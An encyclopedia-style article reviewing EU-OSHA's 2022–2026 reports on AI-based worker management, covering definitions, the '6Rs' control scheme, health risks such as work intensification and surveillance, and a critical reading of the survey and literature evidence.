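# EU-OSHA's reports on managing workers with artificial intelligence

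## The agency, the reports and what they count as AI-based management

The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) is the European Union's information agency for occupational safety and health. Since 2022 it has published a series of reports, policy briefs and discussion papers about software that directs, monitors and evaluates workers. It calls this AI-based worker management (AIWM). The series covers how these systems affect workers' health and how to prevent harm.

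### EU-OSHA's role

The agency dates from 1994, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/126* (2019) sets its present mandate. Its objective is to give EU institutions, member states, employers' organisations and trade unions the information and expertise they need to protect workers. Its twelve tasks include collecting and analysing research, organising conferences, running awareness campaigns, identifying good practice and supplying the European Commission with the expertise it needs to prepare and evaluate legislation. None of them allows it to make rules, inspect workplaces or fine employers. EU directives set binding minimum standards, and member states write them into national law, sometimes in a stricter form, as EU-OSHA explains in *National legislation on safety and health at work*.

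The regulation obliges EU institutions to take EU-OSHA's expertise and existing studies into account when a policy decision calls for new studies. Employers and unions help decide what the agency studies through its management board. Each member state has three seats on the board, one each for government, employers and employees. The Commission has three more, and the European Parliament appoints an independent expert, who has no vote. The board adopts the work programme by a two-thirds majority. In each country a focal point, typically the national authority for safety and health at work, represents the agency and helps carry out the programme.

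In the regulation's preamble, "safety and health" means mental as well as physical health. This matters a good deal for AIWM because most of the harms in the series are psychosocial risks, which are features of how work is designed, organised or managed that can damage mental or physical health.

### The publications

In 2020 EU-OSHA began a four-year research programme on digitalisation and safety at work, which included the AIWM project. Separate projects covered work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing apps, and digital monitoring meant to improve safety, so the AIWM reports discuss those subjects only where they seem relevant.

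The project produced two main reports in 2022. *Artificial intelligence for worker management: an overview* (Christenko, Jankauskaitė and colleagues, 2022) defines the systems, maps their use and reviews the law. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, announced the overview on 24 June 2022. *Artificial intelligence for worker management: implications for occupational safety and health* (Reinhold, Järvis and colleagues, 2022) covers the risks, the possible benefits and prevention.

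Largely the same people, from the research consultancy Visionary Analytics and Tallinn University of Technology, wrote both reports. An author from the survey company Kantar joined them for the second. EU-OSHA commissioned the research, and its staff managed the project. The agency also published the reports and built on them. But each report carries a notice that its contents are "those of the authors alone" and do not necessarily reflect the agency's views, so it would be wrong to cite either as EU-OSHA's official position.

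Three EU-OSHA policy briefs from 2022 draw on the same research and again use the same main title. One, on definitions, uses and implications, came out on 23 June and is 11 pages long. Another covers risks and opportunities, and the third covers prevention measures and makes recommendations.

The main later papers are *Worker management through AI* (19 March 2024), *Worker participation and representation* (27 November 2024), the info sheet *Towards AI-based and algorithmic worker management systems* (20 January 2025) and *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems* (23 April 2026). EU-OSHA lists 31 publications under "AI and worker management", including summaries and slides.

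### The definition and its four steps

Christenko and colleagues define AIWM as a management system that gathers data, often in real time, on the workspace, the workers, their work and the digital tools they use, and feeds the data into an AI-based model. The model either makes decisions about managing workers by itself (automated decision-making) or gives information to a person who decides (semi-automated decision-making). EU data protection law limits full automation by giving people, in principle, a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

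The definition is broad, but it excludes tools that only collect information on employees, which are classed as monitoring. A tool counts as management only if its data feed into some decision about the worker or the work.

They break the process into four steps, which can be illustrated with a warehouse where workers called pickers fetch items from shelves to fill customers' orders. Reinhold and colleagues describe warehouse systems that track how long orders take, along with workers' movements, mistakes and breaks. Christenko and colleagues describe a wristband Amazon has experimented with, which tracks the position of a worker's hand by ultrasound and radio and steers the worker by vibration. The following example combines these technologies into one imaginary system, with invented numbers.

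1. **Collect data.** A scanner and the wristband log the time of every pick, the path of the worker's hand, each wrong item and each pause.
2. **Process them.** The raw log is a long stream of time stamps. Software turns it into a table with a row for each picker: 14 seconds per item, two errors in 300 picks, 22 minutes without a scan.
3. **Produce an output.** This can be a prediction (the order will miss its lorry), a recommendation (fetch the item in aisle 6 next) or a decision (give the next order to a faster picker).
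4. **Act on it.** The actor can be a machine or a person. The wristband vibrates, or a supervisor reads a warning on a screen and speaks to the picker.

In this scheme, the last step can change the work itself, how the workplace is organised, or how workers are disciplined or rewarded. The picker's response then generates new data, which restarts the process. This loop can harm workers' health at more than one point. Constant observation begins with the first step, before the system makes any decisions, while pressure to work faster comes mainly with the last.

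For the first step, the report distinguishes worker monitoring, which captures information during working hours, from worker surveillance, which extends beyond work, for instance to social media posts. Either can supply an AIWM system with data.

### Six ways to control workers, and some ways to support them

The reports use a scheme from a 2020 review of algorithms at work, by the management scholar Katherine Kellogg and colleagues, to describe what the systems do to workers. The scheme has three kinds of control, each with two mechanisms. It is called the "6Rs" because the names of all six mechanisms begin with R. The examples below come from the overview.

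| Kind of control | Mechanism | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Recommending | Suggests a course of action | Call-centre software that tells agents in real time what to do |
| Direction | Restricting | Withholds information or blocks some behaviour | A scheduling tool that hides open shifts from workers it classes as unsuitable |
| Evaluation | Recording | Monitors performance, wellbeing or safety | Software in some Barclays offices that times desk work and toilet breaks |
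| Evaluation | Rating | Scores performance and predicts future performance | Analytics that predict which employees have the greatest potential |
| Discipline | Replacing | Singles out low performers for replacement | Analytics that flag underperformers, combined with automatic recruitment |
| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives high performers something extra | Points and badges borrowed from games |

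A single system can use several of these at once. The wristband recommends a movement and records it. If that record feeds into a score that determines who gets the better shifts, the wristband also helps rate and reward workers.

Christenko and colleagues acknowledge that management without AI relies on the same mechanisms. A foreman with a stopwatch and a notebook, for example, also records and rates work. According to an expert they interviewed, AI changes the character of the monitoring. It is hard to avoid because it is built into the devices people work with. It is also comprehensive, analyses data at once, and can respond to the worker. This is one interviewee's view, not a measured result, but it explains why Christenko and colleagues treat AIWM as a new subject.

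The reports cover tools that support workers as well as tools that control them. Publicis Groupe, a French advertising company, has a platform called Marcel that connects more than 80,000 employees and finds colleagues who can help with a task. Other tools look for signs of emotional distress so that managers can act early against conflict or bullying. The reports also describe devices that measure fatigue and chatbots that workers can talk to about their mental health.

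A system can both control and support workers, often using the same data. EU-OSHA's brief on prevention describes a system that directs workers and also warns them about poor posture. In the warehouse, a log of hand movements could help identify a strained shoulder or a slow picker. Interviewees also told Christenko and colleagues that a collaboration platform like Marcel can lead to overwork, because such tools often push employees to be available around the clock. So a label such as "support tool" does not reliably indicate how a system will affect the people who use it.

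### AI or a simple algorithm?

It is not always possible to determine how much AI a given case of "AI-based worker management" involves, or whether it involves any. Christenko and colleagues list this among the limits of their literature review, explaining that organisations often fail to distinguish AI from simple rule-based algorithms when they describe new ways of managing workers. Reinhold and colleagues report the same problem but attribute the confusion to scholars.

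In the interviews, several academic experts on AI said that most organisations use simple algorithms and mistake them for AI. Companies that sell AI can be unclear about the term too. EU-OSHA's brief on definitions cites a 2019 count by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which found that about 1,580 of 2,830 (56%) self-declared AI start-ups in 13 European countries used AI.

Christenko and colleagues follow the AI researcher Pei Wang in reserving "intelligence" for systems that adapt while "operating with incomplete knowledge and resources". Such a system does not have the right answer in advance and lacks the data, time or computing power to derive it, so it gives the best approximation it can find. They use a modern thermostat as an example of a system that adapts but is not intelligent. It adjusts the heating to the weather outside, but a programmer has specified the correct response beforehand,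 such as how much to lower the heating when the outside temperature rises by a given amount.

The same distinction applies to the warehouse. If a manager types in a limit of 15 seconds per item and the software warns anyone who takes longer, it works like a thermostat. The software counts as AI by this test if it learns from a year of past orders how long a pick should take, given the shelf, the weight of the item and the hour of the day, and warns anyone who falls behind its estimate.

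The test is helpful, but the reports do not apply it consistently. They also adopt the definition in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, which includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches and some statistical ones. A program made of hand-written rules might meet that definition even if it works like a thermostat. Christenko and colleagues also associate simple algorithms with deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output, and newer, self-learning AI with non-deterministic behaviour. This oversimplifies, because a model that has finished learning can also be deterministic.

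The overview also treats algorithmic management as a form of AIWM. This is the use of algorithms to assign, monitor and evaluate work, and the glossary describes it as the subtype that runs on simple algorithms without "intelligence". Read literally, the term AI-based management therefore covers some systems that don't use AI. In its January 2025 info sheet, EU-OSHA instead spells out AIWM as "AI and algorithm-based worker management", which more accurately describes what the series had covered from the start.

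The difference may hardly matter to a picker, since a warning for slowness creates the same pressure whether a manager set the limit or a model estimated it. The harms that Reinhold and colleagues describe come largely from work pace, monitoring and loss of control over one's job, none of which requires machine learning. EU-OSHA had published a similar view before the series began. According to EUROGIP's *OSH, future of work and artificial intelligence* (2019), an agency discussion paper from that year concluded that the risk to workers comes from how employers implement AI, not from the technology itself. On this view, evidence about a crude rule-based system is still evidence about the health risks of AIWM, but it can't show that AI itself caused the harm or makes it worse.

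The difference matters more for prevention. A safety representative can read a 15-second limit and argue about it, but Christenko and colleagues note that even the programmers of a self-learning system often do not completely understand the algorithm it has arrived at. Unlike a fixed rule, such a system may also change after someone has checked it, so EU-OSHA recommends repeating the risk assessment periodically, with workers involved, in case a system that was once safe has become harmful.

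## What the literature and expert interviews say about risks to workers

The two main reports of 2022 base their account of health risks mostly on published literature and interviews with experts. They include no measurements of workers' health of their own, so the account depends heavily on the quality of those sources.

### How the authors gathered the evidence

For the overview, Christenko and colleagues started with texts recommended by advisers, interviewees and EU-OSHA, followed up the references in them, and then searched for more. They collected 242 documents: about 80 peer-reviewed papers, 77 policy documents and reports from international bodies or companies, 50 items of grey literature such as news articles, 20 working papers, and 15 books or chapters. They tried to check each document's claims against other sources, but acknowledge that this was not always possible on such a new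 and narrow subject.

Reinhold and colleagues searched six databases for the second report and included 138 papers. They combined "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "algorithmic management" with terms for occupational health. They also tried "worker monitoring" and "worker surveillance", but got too many hits. Leaving these terms out probably excluded some of the literature on electronic monitoring, which bears directly on one of the main risks they discuss. They describe how they screened papers for relevance but don't mention grading them by quality.

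Both reports cite 22 interviews, apparently the same ones. The interviewees were academics, think tanks and advocacy groups, public bodies, social partners, and people who develop AIWM tools or advise on them. The groups did not include workers managed by such systems.

The overview also drew on a questionnaire sent to EU-OSHA's 31 focal points in early 2021, but only 15 returned it, some with incomplete answers. A second questionnaire, sent to 118 national stakeholders to fill the gaps, brought two replies, one from Lithuania and one from Luxembourg. The overview suggests that the pandemic and the approaching summer break explain the low response, although the survey ran from 12 April to 10 May. Both questionnaires were mainly about national laws and policies, so the poor response weakens the overview's account of regulation more than its account of health.

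### Work intensification

Work intensification is one of the risks the literature reports most often. It means workers have to do more, or work faster, in the same time.

Warehouse managers use the tracking data to find and remove pauses that look unnecessary, and some warehouses reward workers who finish a task in half the required time. In the imaginary warehouse described earlier, a picker took 14 seconds per item and so picked about 257 items an hour. If the system lowers the limit to 12 seconds, the picker has to reach for 300 items an hour.

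Reinhold and colleagues describe two ways this can lead to injury. The first is strain. Repetitive work keeps using the same muscles, and a faster pace gives them less time to recover between movements. Each movement then takes more effort, which raises the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, joints or tendons). People in a hurry also pay less attention to how they bend and reach.

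These systems can also cause accidents. A worker who cannot meet a target safely may remove the guard from a machine or take a more dangerous delivery route. Colleagues also have less time to talk, so they pass on less of what they know about hazards. A software malfunction could kill someone more directly, for example by sending a picker into the path of a vehicle.

It is well established in ergonomics that fast, repetitive work strains the body, whether a foreman or an algorithm sets the pace. The evidence that AI-based worker management (AIWM) makes people work faster is weaker. It comes mainly from descriptions of particular workplaces, without measurements from before and after a system was introduced.

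### Surveillance

Monitoring can put pressure on workers even without direct orders. Barclays, a British bank, used software that timed desk work and toilet breaks and alerted workers when a break exceeded what the algorithm treated as acceptable. Disney Resorts displayed its laundry staff's performance in traffic-light colours on an electronic leader board, which workers called "the electronic whip". They struggled to keep up and started skipping bathroom breaks.

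The Disney board showed workers' results to colleagues as well as supervisors, so workers felt pressure from both. Reinhold and colleagues warn that such displays can create unhealthy competition, anxiety and low self-esteem. More generally, people who know that a system records every pause may skip breaks they need and avoid talking to colleagues. They may also fear losing their job over a bad score. Reinhold and colleagues connect this with exhaustion, stress and anxiety, and cite reports of such fears among drivers with AI-powered cameras in their vehicles.

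They also use the term "techno-stress" for the harmful psychological effects of new technology. It includes techno-anxiety, such as panic at having too little time to understand a system and finish the work, and techno-fatigue, which is mental exhaustion along with doubts about whether the technology is useful.

The Disney case is good evidence that monitoring can change behaviour in an unhealthy way, but weaker evidence about illness, because Reinhold and colleagues report no health measurements and no comparison with a laundry without a board. The board may also have been a simple counter without AI.

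### Loss of job control

Job control is a worker's say over how, when and how fast to work. A system that sets the content, pace and schedule of work can take most of it away. Reinhold and colleagues use the idea of a "margin of manoeuvre", the freedom to find a way of meeting a target without damaging one's health. A warehouse picker with a sore right shoulder might save the high shelves for later or use the other arm, but can't do either if a wristband directs every movement.

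Robert Karasek's demand-control model, published in 1979, classifies jobs by how much they demand and how much control the worker has. A surgeon's job, for example, is demanding, but surgeons can make many decisions about how to handle the load. The model predicts the worst effects on mental health in "high-strain" jobs, which combine high demands with low control. AIWM can make a job more high-strain both by raising the pace and by removing choices that would help the worker cope with it.

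Reinhold and colleagues add that low control is associated with more sickness absence and poorer performance. An employer who installs a system to raise productivity could therefore lose part of the gain.

Alessandro Delfanti's study of an Amazon warehouse in Italy is one of the report's few workplace examples from a regular employer in the EU. He found that algorithmic direction deprives workers of knowledge they need to do their jobs. Workers who follow software instructions on where to find an item, which box to use and how much tape to cut have little reason to learn these things themselves, and become more dependent on the instructions. Reinhold and colleagues cite the study as evidence of lost knowledge, not of illness. They rely on interviewees and other literature to associate deskilling with boredom, stress and lower job satisfaction.

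### Isolation, discrimination, opacity and workers as data

Later versions of Karasek's model add support from colleagues and supervisors as a third factor. AIWM can reduce both kinds of support, because a fast pace leaves little time to talk and software may take over part of a supervisor's role. Reinhold and colleagues link loneliness to depression, anxiety and higher blood pressure, but the blood pressure study was about loneliness in general. However, they also cite a finding that people were more inclined to quit when a human agent failed to keep the employer's commitments than when an algorithm did.

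Discrimination can arise from biased software or from the personal data it uses to make decisions on hiring, appraisal and promotion. Discrimination is a recognised cause of stress. EU law restricts the collection of sensitive data, but software can infer emotional wellbeing and the like from non-sensitive data, and employees may consent because they fear losing their jobs.

These problems are harder to challenge when the systems are opaque. According to Reinhold and colleagues, most managers and workers do not know how the systems work, and some workers do not know that one is monitoring them. As evidence that developers are secretive, they cite a survey which found that only 6% of 400 algorithms presented at two leading AI conferences came with their code. The survey covered academic publishing, so it is weak evidence about the products employers buy.

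They also warn of "datafication", which means treating workers as collections of digital data. In a warehouse log, a picker who stops for 40 seconds to help a colleague looks the same as one who stops for no reason. Managers who look only at the log would count the help against the picker.

### The claimed benefits

The same data could also protect workers. A system can detect that someone is working at height without a harness, warn the person and alert a control centre. It can also check for missing protective gear or harmful postures. These are the most convincing benefits that Reinhold and colleagues describe, because the hazard is visible and the remedy is usually obvious.

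Mental health is harder to monitor. Software can look for signs of stress in speech or writing, but people react to stress differently, so a reliable system needs a lot of data on each user. The report's most specific figures come from a 2018 model by Estevez-Mujica and Quintane, which explained about 34% of the variance in burnout and 37% in exhaustion. That might be enough to identify a department in trouble, but the model could easily be wrong about any one person. A warning also doesn't by itself reduce the workload, and Reinhold and colleagues point out that an employer could use risk profiles to dismiss vulnerable workers instead of adapting their jobs.

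Workers may also be less keen on such tools than the headline figures suggest. In a survey of 12,000 employees in 11 countries by the software company Oracle and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, 83% wanted their employer to provide digital mental health support, but only 28% would use a chatbot to answer health questions.

Adapted workstations could help older or disabled workers in particular. The report cites a Japanese office where the time workers spent moving rose from about 313 to 347 minutes a day after the employer introduced an AI-based monitoring system. But the employer had also renovated the office, installed height-adjustable desks and let people choose where to work, so the AI may have contributed little or nothing. A personalised workstation can also cause strain if a colleague uses it without knowing how to readjust it.

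The interviewees thought AIWM had high potential to improve safety, but that most organisations use it to raise productivity and profits instead. This is their informed opinion, not a count of what employers buy. Several also said that the effect depends on the employer, because one that manages by command will use a tool to control workers, while one that involves its workers may use the same tool to support them.

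The benefits remain about as uncertain in later reviews. In *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*, Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence for positive outcomes as limited and largely theoretical. Workers who gain more flexible hours often also face new forms of control. In their systematic review, *Synthesizing the Ambivalent Effects of Algorithmic Management on Workers' Well-Being*, Abramova and Voronin (2025) also contrast economic efficiency with workers' complaints.

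### Borrowed examples and speculation

The 2022 reports are about the EU and four neighbouring countries, but many of their examples come from elsewhere, including Barclays in Britain and Disney in the United States. Several others concern platform work, such as Uber and Lyft drivers who briefly switched off the app to avoid long trips or dangerous neighbourhoods. Reinhold and colleagues argue that similar conflicts can arise wherever a system tracks and directs people. That is reasonable, but many platform workers also have unstable incomes and few employment rights, which can cause anxiety even where no algorithm manages the work.

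Much of the second report is about what "might" or "can" happen. The report explains that research on how AIWM affects workers was still rare, and that most studies had looked at benefits for business. The caution is appropriate, but the report often builds one cautious statement on another. If AIWM might reduce conversation, which might cause loneliness, which might cause illness, then the illness is much less certain than any single step suggests.

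The report's weakest passage is on 5G radiation. It argues that AIWM may require stronger wireless networks, which would expose workers to stronger electromagnetic fields, and lists possible effects from headaches to sperm damage and cancer. But the report only presumes that AIWM systems would use 5G, and it acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether 5G has any health effects. The passage also adds nothing to the report's argument about pace, surveillance or control.

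### Reviews and worker studies from 2025 and 2026

More direct evidence has since appeared. For *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (2025), Martín, Jelenko and colleagues screened more than 600 papers from 2022 to 2024 and kept 33, along with six institutional reports. The papers had to be peer-reviewed and present direct evidence, such as survey data, interviews or case studies. They conclude that algorithmic management brings excessive workloads and time pressure while reducing control and social contact.

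*Occupational safety and health on digital labour platforms*, a review by Todolí-Signes, Martín-Pozuelo and colleagues for the Swedish Work Environment Authority (2025), lists the same main risks as the 2022 account, but for platform work. It supports that account, though not quite independently, because the team took EU-OSHA's earlier work as a starting point and the two EU-OSHA staff members who managed the second report were observers.

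**Work intensification.** Röttgen, Dzaack and colleagues surveyed 297 people in Germany who did online click work, warehouse work or deliveries (*Algorithmic management*, 2025). Work pace was 0.35 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in algorithmic management. This supports the first step of the argument, for which the 2022 report had little more than examples.

The evidence on injuries is less consistent. *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents* (Nilsson, Bodin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 978 drivers and warehouse workers in Sweden, excluding platform workers. Accidents that led to sick leave were 1.92 times as common among workers with high exposure to algorithmic management as among those with little or none. Frequent musculoskeletal pain was 1.54 times as common, but the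 association with pain was not statistically significant among the 378 warehouse workers alone. The study therefore does not confirm that tracking warehouse workers leads to strain injuries, though its warehouse sample was too small to rule this out.

Nilsson and colleagues' accident finding, which comes from Sweden, may not apply everywhere either. In *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland to OSH Pulse, a 2022 telephone survey. When they let the association with accidents vary by country, it was statistically significant only in Greece and Sweden.

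**Surveillance.** Müller and colleagues also compared three functions of algorithmic management. The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no association, and 1.12 means the odds of a health problem were 12% higher among workers who reported the function. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Function | Fatigue | Stress, depression or anxiety | Musculoskeletal problems | Headaches or eyestrain | Accidents or injuries |
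|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.12* | 1.11* | 1.09* | 1.09* | 1.14* |
| Task allocation | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.07* | 1.08* | 1.04 |
| Performance rating | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.09* | 1.17* | 1.04 |

Of the three main risks, monitoring has the most consistent evidence. In the survey, it was the only function with a significant link to all five problems. But the differences between functions are small and their margins of error overlap, so the survey does not establish that monitoring is worse than the other two. The question was also broad enough to include a manager who checks up on someone through an ordinary computer. Still, Röttgen and colleagues found that monitoring correlated most strongly with irritation of the four functions they measured, and the review *The algorithmic management paradox* (2026) ranks the psychological harm of surveillance used to control workers among the best-supported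 findings in the field.

**Loss of job control.** The association with job control is smaller. In the German survey, a rise of one standard deviation in algorithmic management went with a fall of 0.15 standard deviations in autonomy. Ma, Chen and Jing (2026), in *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health*, surveyed 338 employees in China and found that frustrated autonomy accounted for part of the link between algorithmic management and lower wellbeing, and fear of replacement by AI accounted for another part. They assumed on theoretical grounds that frustrated autonomy comes before that fear, so the survey does not prove that one leads to the other.

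Estimates of the overall effect on mental health differ widely. In the Swedish study, severe psychological distress was 2.12 times as common among workers with high exposure, and the association held for drivers and warehouse workers. In the European survey, each additional function was associated with 6% higher odds of stress, depression or anxiety, or about 19% higher odds for all three functions combined.

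Part of the gap probably comes from the samples. Nilsson and colleagues recruited through social media, which may have attracted workers with complaints, and only 84 people were in their high-exposure group. The statistical methods also differ, because Müller and colleagues adjusted for work stressors that included time pressure and lack of autonomy. If algorithmic management harms people by speeding up their work and taking away their control, this adjustment removes much of the harm from the estimate, so the 6% probably understates the total effect. In both studies, workers reported their exposure and health at the same time, so neither study can establish that algorithmic management caused the difference in health.

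## What surveys and patents show

Literature and interviews can suggest how AIWM might harm people, but they can't show how common AIWM is or whether workplaces that use it have more health risks than others. No single database records its use, and company surveys about AI in general give widely different results. Christenko and colleagues cite one by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 58% of firms had adopted AI in at least one area, and one by the network company Juniper, in which 22% had. For better numbers, they used two large European surveys from 2019.

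### Four stand-ins for AIWM

ESENER, EU-OSHA's recurring survey of how workplaces manage health and safety risks, is the more important of the two. The 2019 round, ESENER-3, covers workplaces with at least five employees. The person who knows best how each workplace manages health and safety answers for it. That person probably knows what equipment the workplace has, but may know much less about how that equipment affects the people who work with it.

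ESENER-3 included the question "Does your establishment use any of the following digital technologies for work?", with six possible answers. Most workplaces had desktop computers (87%) and laptops or other mobile devices (77%), so these are weak indicators of how workers are managed. Christenko and colleagues used the other four as stand-ins for AIWM. The shares below cover about 37,300 EU workplaces, weighted to represent all workplaces of that size.

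| Technology | Workplaces using it in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Robots that interact with workers | 4% |
| Machines, systems or computers that determine the content or pace of work | 12% |
| Machines, systems or computers that monitor workers' performance | 8% |
| Wearable devices, such as smart watches, data glasses or other sensors | 5% |

None of these descriptions mentions AI. A conveyor belt can set the pace of work without it, and a sensor may warn of gas without reporting anything about the worker to a manager. The list could also miss some AIWM, such as software that ranks job applicants. So the figures show roughly how many workplaces had equipment that could support AIWM, not how many practised it.

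The experts Christenko and colleagues interviewed expected healthcare, logistics and manufacturing to lead in adopting AIWM. In the survey, pace-setting systems were most common in manufacturing (23% of workplaces), and performance monitoring was most common in transport and storage and in finance (17% each). But only 10% of healthcare workplaces had pace-setting systems and 6% monitored performance, both below average. Some experts also expected richer countries to adopt AIWM first, but the survey showed no such pattern.

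The European Company Survey of the same year produced very different results. It asked workplaces what share of their employees had their pace of work set by a machine or computer, and 46% reported at least some. In Greece, ESENER-3 found pace-setting systems in 22% of workplaces, while the company survey found machines or computers setting the pace for some staff in about 74%.

The wording probably explains much of this gap. ESENER-3 listed pace-setting systems among digital technologies, after computers and robots, which may have led people to think of special equipment. The company survey asked about the effect on employees, so any machine that makes someone wait could count. Christenko and colleagues give the example of programmers waiting for their software to compile. A workplace also counted towards the 46% if only a few people were affected, and in 16% of workplaces fewer than a fifth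 of the staff were. The 12% is therefore the better guide to AIWM, but the size of the gap shows that any such figure depends heavily on the question asked.

### Workplaces with the technologies report more risks

ESENER-3 also asked which health and safety risks were present. Reinhold and colleagues compared the answers from workplaces with and without the four technologies. The table shows some of these comparisons.

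| Risk present in the workplace | With pace-setting systems | With performance monitoring | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 59% | 60% | 47% |
| Fear of job loss | 20% | 22% | 13% |
| Long or irregular hours | 32% | 34% | 24% |
| Repetitive hand or arm movements | 77% | 76% | 63% |
| Heat, cold or draughts | 49% | 48% | 36% |
| Difficult customers, patients or pupils | 61% | 66% | 62% |

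Reinhold and colleagues label the comparison group "no digital technologies", but it probably consists of workplaces with none of the four stand-ins. In this group 61% reported prolonged sitting, the same share as among all EU workplaces that year, which would be surprising if none of them had computers.

The differences in time pressure and fear of job loss fit the account of AIWM as a source of psychosocial risk, but nearly everything else differs too. Workplaces that use software to monitor performance also report heat, cold or draughts more often, which the software doesn't cause. A more likely explanation for the differences is that these workplaces are larger and more industrial, and such workplaces have more of most risks whatever software they use. Workplaces with pace-setting systems report difficult customers about as often as the rest, perhaps because such customers are common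 in shops, schools and hospitals.

### What remains after adjustment

To deal with this problem, Reinhold and colleagues ran a separate regression for each technology. This estimates the association between the technology and each reported risk while holding constant the workplace's size, sector, type of worker representation and other reported risks. The models use the risks a workplace reports to predict whether it uses the technology, not the reverse.

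The final model for pace-setting systems gives an odds ratio of 1.26 for time pressure. If a workplace that reports no time pressure has a 12% chance of using such a system, its odds are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. An otherwise similar workplace that does report time pressure would have odds of 0.136 × 1.26, or 0.172, which is a probability of 0.172/1.172, or 14.7%.

This is a modest difference. The raw percentages in the table correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.6, so much of the raw gap seems to come from other differences between the workplaces. The gap in fear of job loss shrinks even more. For monitoring, its odds ratio falls from about 1.9 in the raw data to 1.14 in the fullest model, where it is no longer statistically significant. Time pressure is also not significantly associated with monitoring after adjustment. These results fit poorly with the later worker surveys, where monitoring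 had the most consistent links to health problems, but those surveys asked workers about their own health rather than asking a safety manager about the workplace.

The association between time pressure and pace-setting systems is fairly stable across the models, with odds ratios between 1.20 and 1.26, but the evidence for it is less solid than the final model suggests. Reinhold and colleagues arrived at that model by removing variables until only statistically significant ones were left, which tends to make the remaining associations look more certain than they are. The fullest model, which also includes preventive measures such as stress action plans, gives an odds ratio of 1.24, but this is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. It also includes only 2,794 workplaces, compared with 13,512 in the simplest model for pace-setting systems, and none from the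 smallest size class of five to nine employees.

ESENER-3 surveyed each workplace only once, so even a larger sample would not show what causes what. A pace-setting system may create time pressure, but a warehouse that is already behind on orders may also buy one to catch up. Predicting the technology from the risk does not separate these explanations, and reversing the prediction would not either.

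Reinhold and colleagues are inconsistent about whether robots make work more repetitive. They write in the main text that their results imply that using robots "fosters more repetitive work", but warn in the annex that it is unclear whether the technology creates the risk, since jobs with repetitive hand movements might use robots more often. They consider it more likely that workplaces under time pressure tend to adopt robots than that robots create the pressure.

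Another result in the annex illustrates why it is right. In the fullest model for pace-setting systems, workplaces with an increased risk of slips, trips and falls had about 31% lower odds of using one. It is much more plausible that these workplaces are less suited to such systems than that the systems prevent falls. Likewise, the robot result doesn't show that robots cause repetitive work.

### Few workplaces had discussed the effects

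In ESENER-3, 34% of workplaces with pace-setting systems reported having discussed how their digital technologies might affect health and safety. The share was 36% for workplaces with robots, 38% for those with performance monitoring and 51% for those with wearables.

Even these low figures may be too high, because the survey did not ask about each technology separately. A workplace with both wearables and desktop computers could answer yes even if it had discussed only desk chairs. Reinhold and colleagues present the figures as evidence about whether employees were consulted, but according to the annex, the survey asked only whether the establishment had discussed the technologies' effects, which managers might have done among themselves.

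Among all workplaces with any digital technology, including ordinary computers, 24% had discussed its effects on employees. The share was higher in larger workplaces, at 39% of those with at least 250 employees compared with 21% of those with five to nine. The most common topic was the need for continuous training (77%), and the least common was fear of job loss (21%). Work intensity or time pressure came up in 72% of the discussions at workplaces that monitored performance, compared with 56% at those that did not. Some employers who use monitoring evidently connect it with pressure.

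### ESENER 2024

The next round of the survey ran from May to October 2024 and covered 41,458 workplaces in 30 countries, according to EU-OSHA's *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*. The agency revised the questions on technology. In the list it presents from this round, an item on systems "automatically allocating tasks, working time or shifts to workers" replaces the one on determining the content or pace of work. The monitoring item now includes behaviour as well as performance, and a new item covers machines, systems and computers that use AI to perform work tasks.

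The new wording is closer to AIWM because it excludes machines such as conveyor belts, which do not allocate shifts. However, the new round has no figure directly comparable to the 12% from 2019, so the two rounds can't show whether pace-setting systems have spread. The AI item does not fill that gap, because an employer that uses AI only to translate documents, and not to manage anyone, could still answer yes.

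Among workplaces with at least one digital technology, the share that discussed the effects of such technology rose from 24% in 2019 to 35% in 2024, according to EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns*. It also reports that 34% of companies linked digital technology to increased work intensity as a risk, and 32% to information overload. The respondents spoke for their workplaces and had little reason to exaggerate such problems.

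Risk assessments covered the use of digital technologies in 43% of EU workplaces. The share ranged from 24% in France to 62% in Spain. These assessments may have covered scheduling software or only screen height.

### What workers report

Surveys of workers produce much higher figures for monitoring than ESENER-3 did. For Belli and De Keulenaer (2025), in *OSH Pulse 2025*, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 25,688 workers in the EU by mobile phone in March and April 2025. EU-OSHA commissioned the survey, a successor to the 2022 one that Müller and colleagues analysed. One question began, "To your knowledge, does the organisation where you work use digital technologies to…?" The answers most relevant to AIWM were:

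- automatically allocate tasks, working time or shifts to the worker: 27%
- have the worker's performance rated by third parties, such as customers or colleagues: 26%
- give automated instructions or directions to complete the work: 26%
- supervise or monitor the worker's own work and behaviour: 25%

Manual and farm workers reported monitoring only somewhat more often (30%) than people in professional, technical or senior administrative jobs (23%), which shows that monitoring extends beyond warehouses and factories. Most monitoring also takes place outside platform work. Only 5% of workers had earned any income through a digital platform in the previous year, and those who earned most of their income that way reported monitoring about as often (27%) as workers in general.

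Respondents also answered a question about how digital technologies affect their work. Nearly half (48%) said that the technologies determine the speed or pace of their work, 28% that they increase their workload, and 16% that they reduce their ability to decide how to do their work. The 48% is limited evidence of work intensification because the question covered all the digital technologies that people use at work, including laptops and desktop computers, and an overflowing inbox can set the pace of work too. A technology can also determine the pace without raising it, so the 28% who reported a heavier workload are closer to what Reinhold and colleagues meant by intensification.

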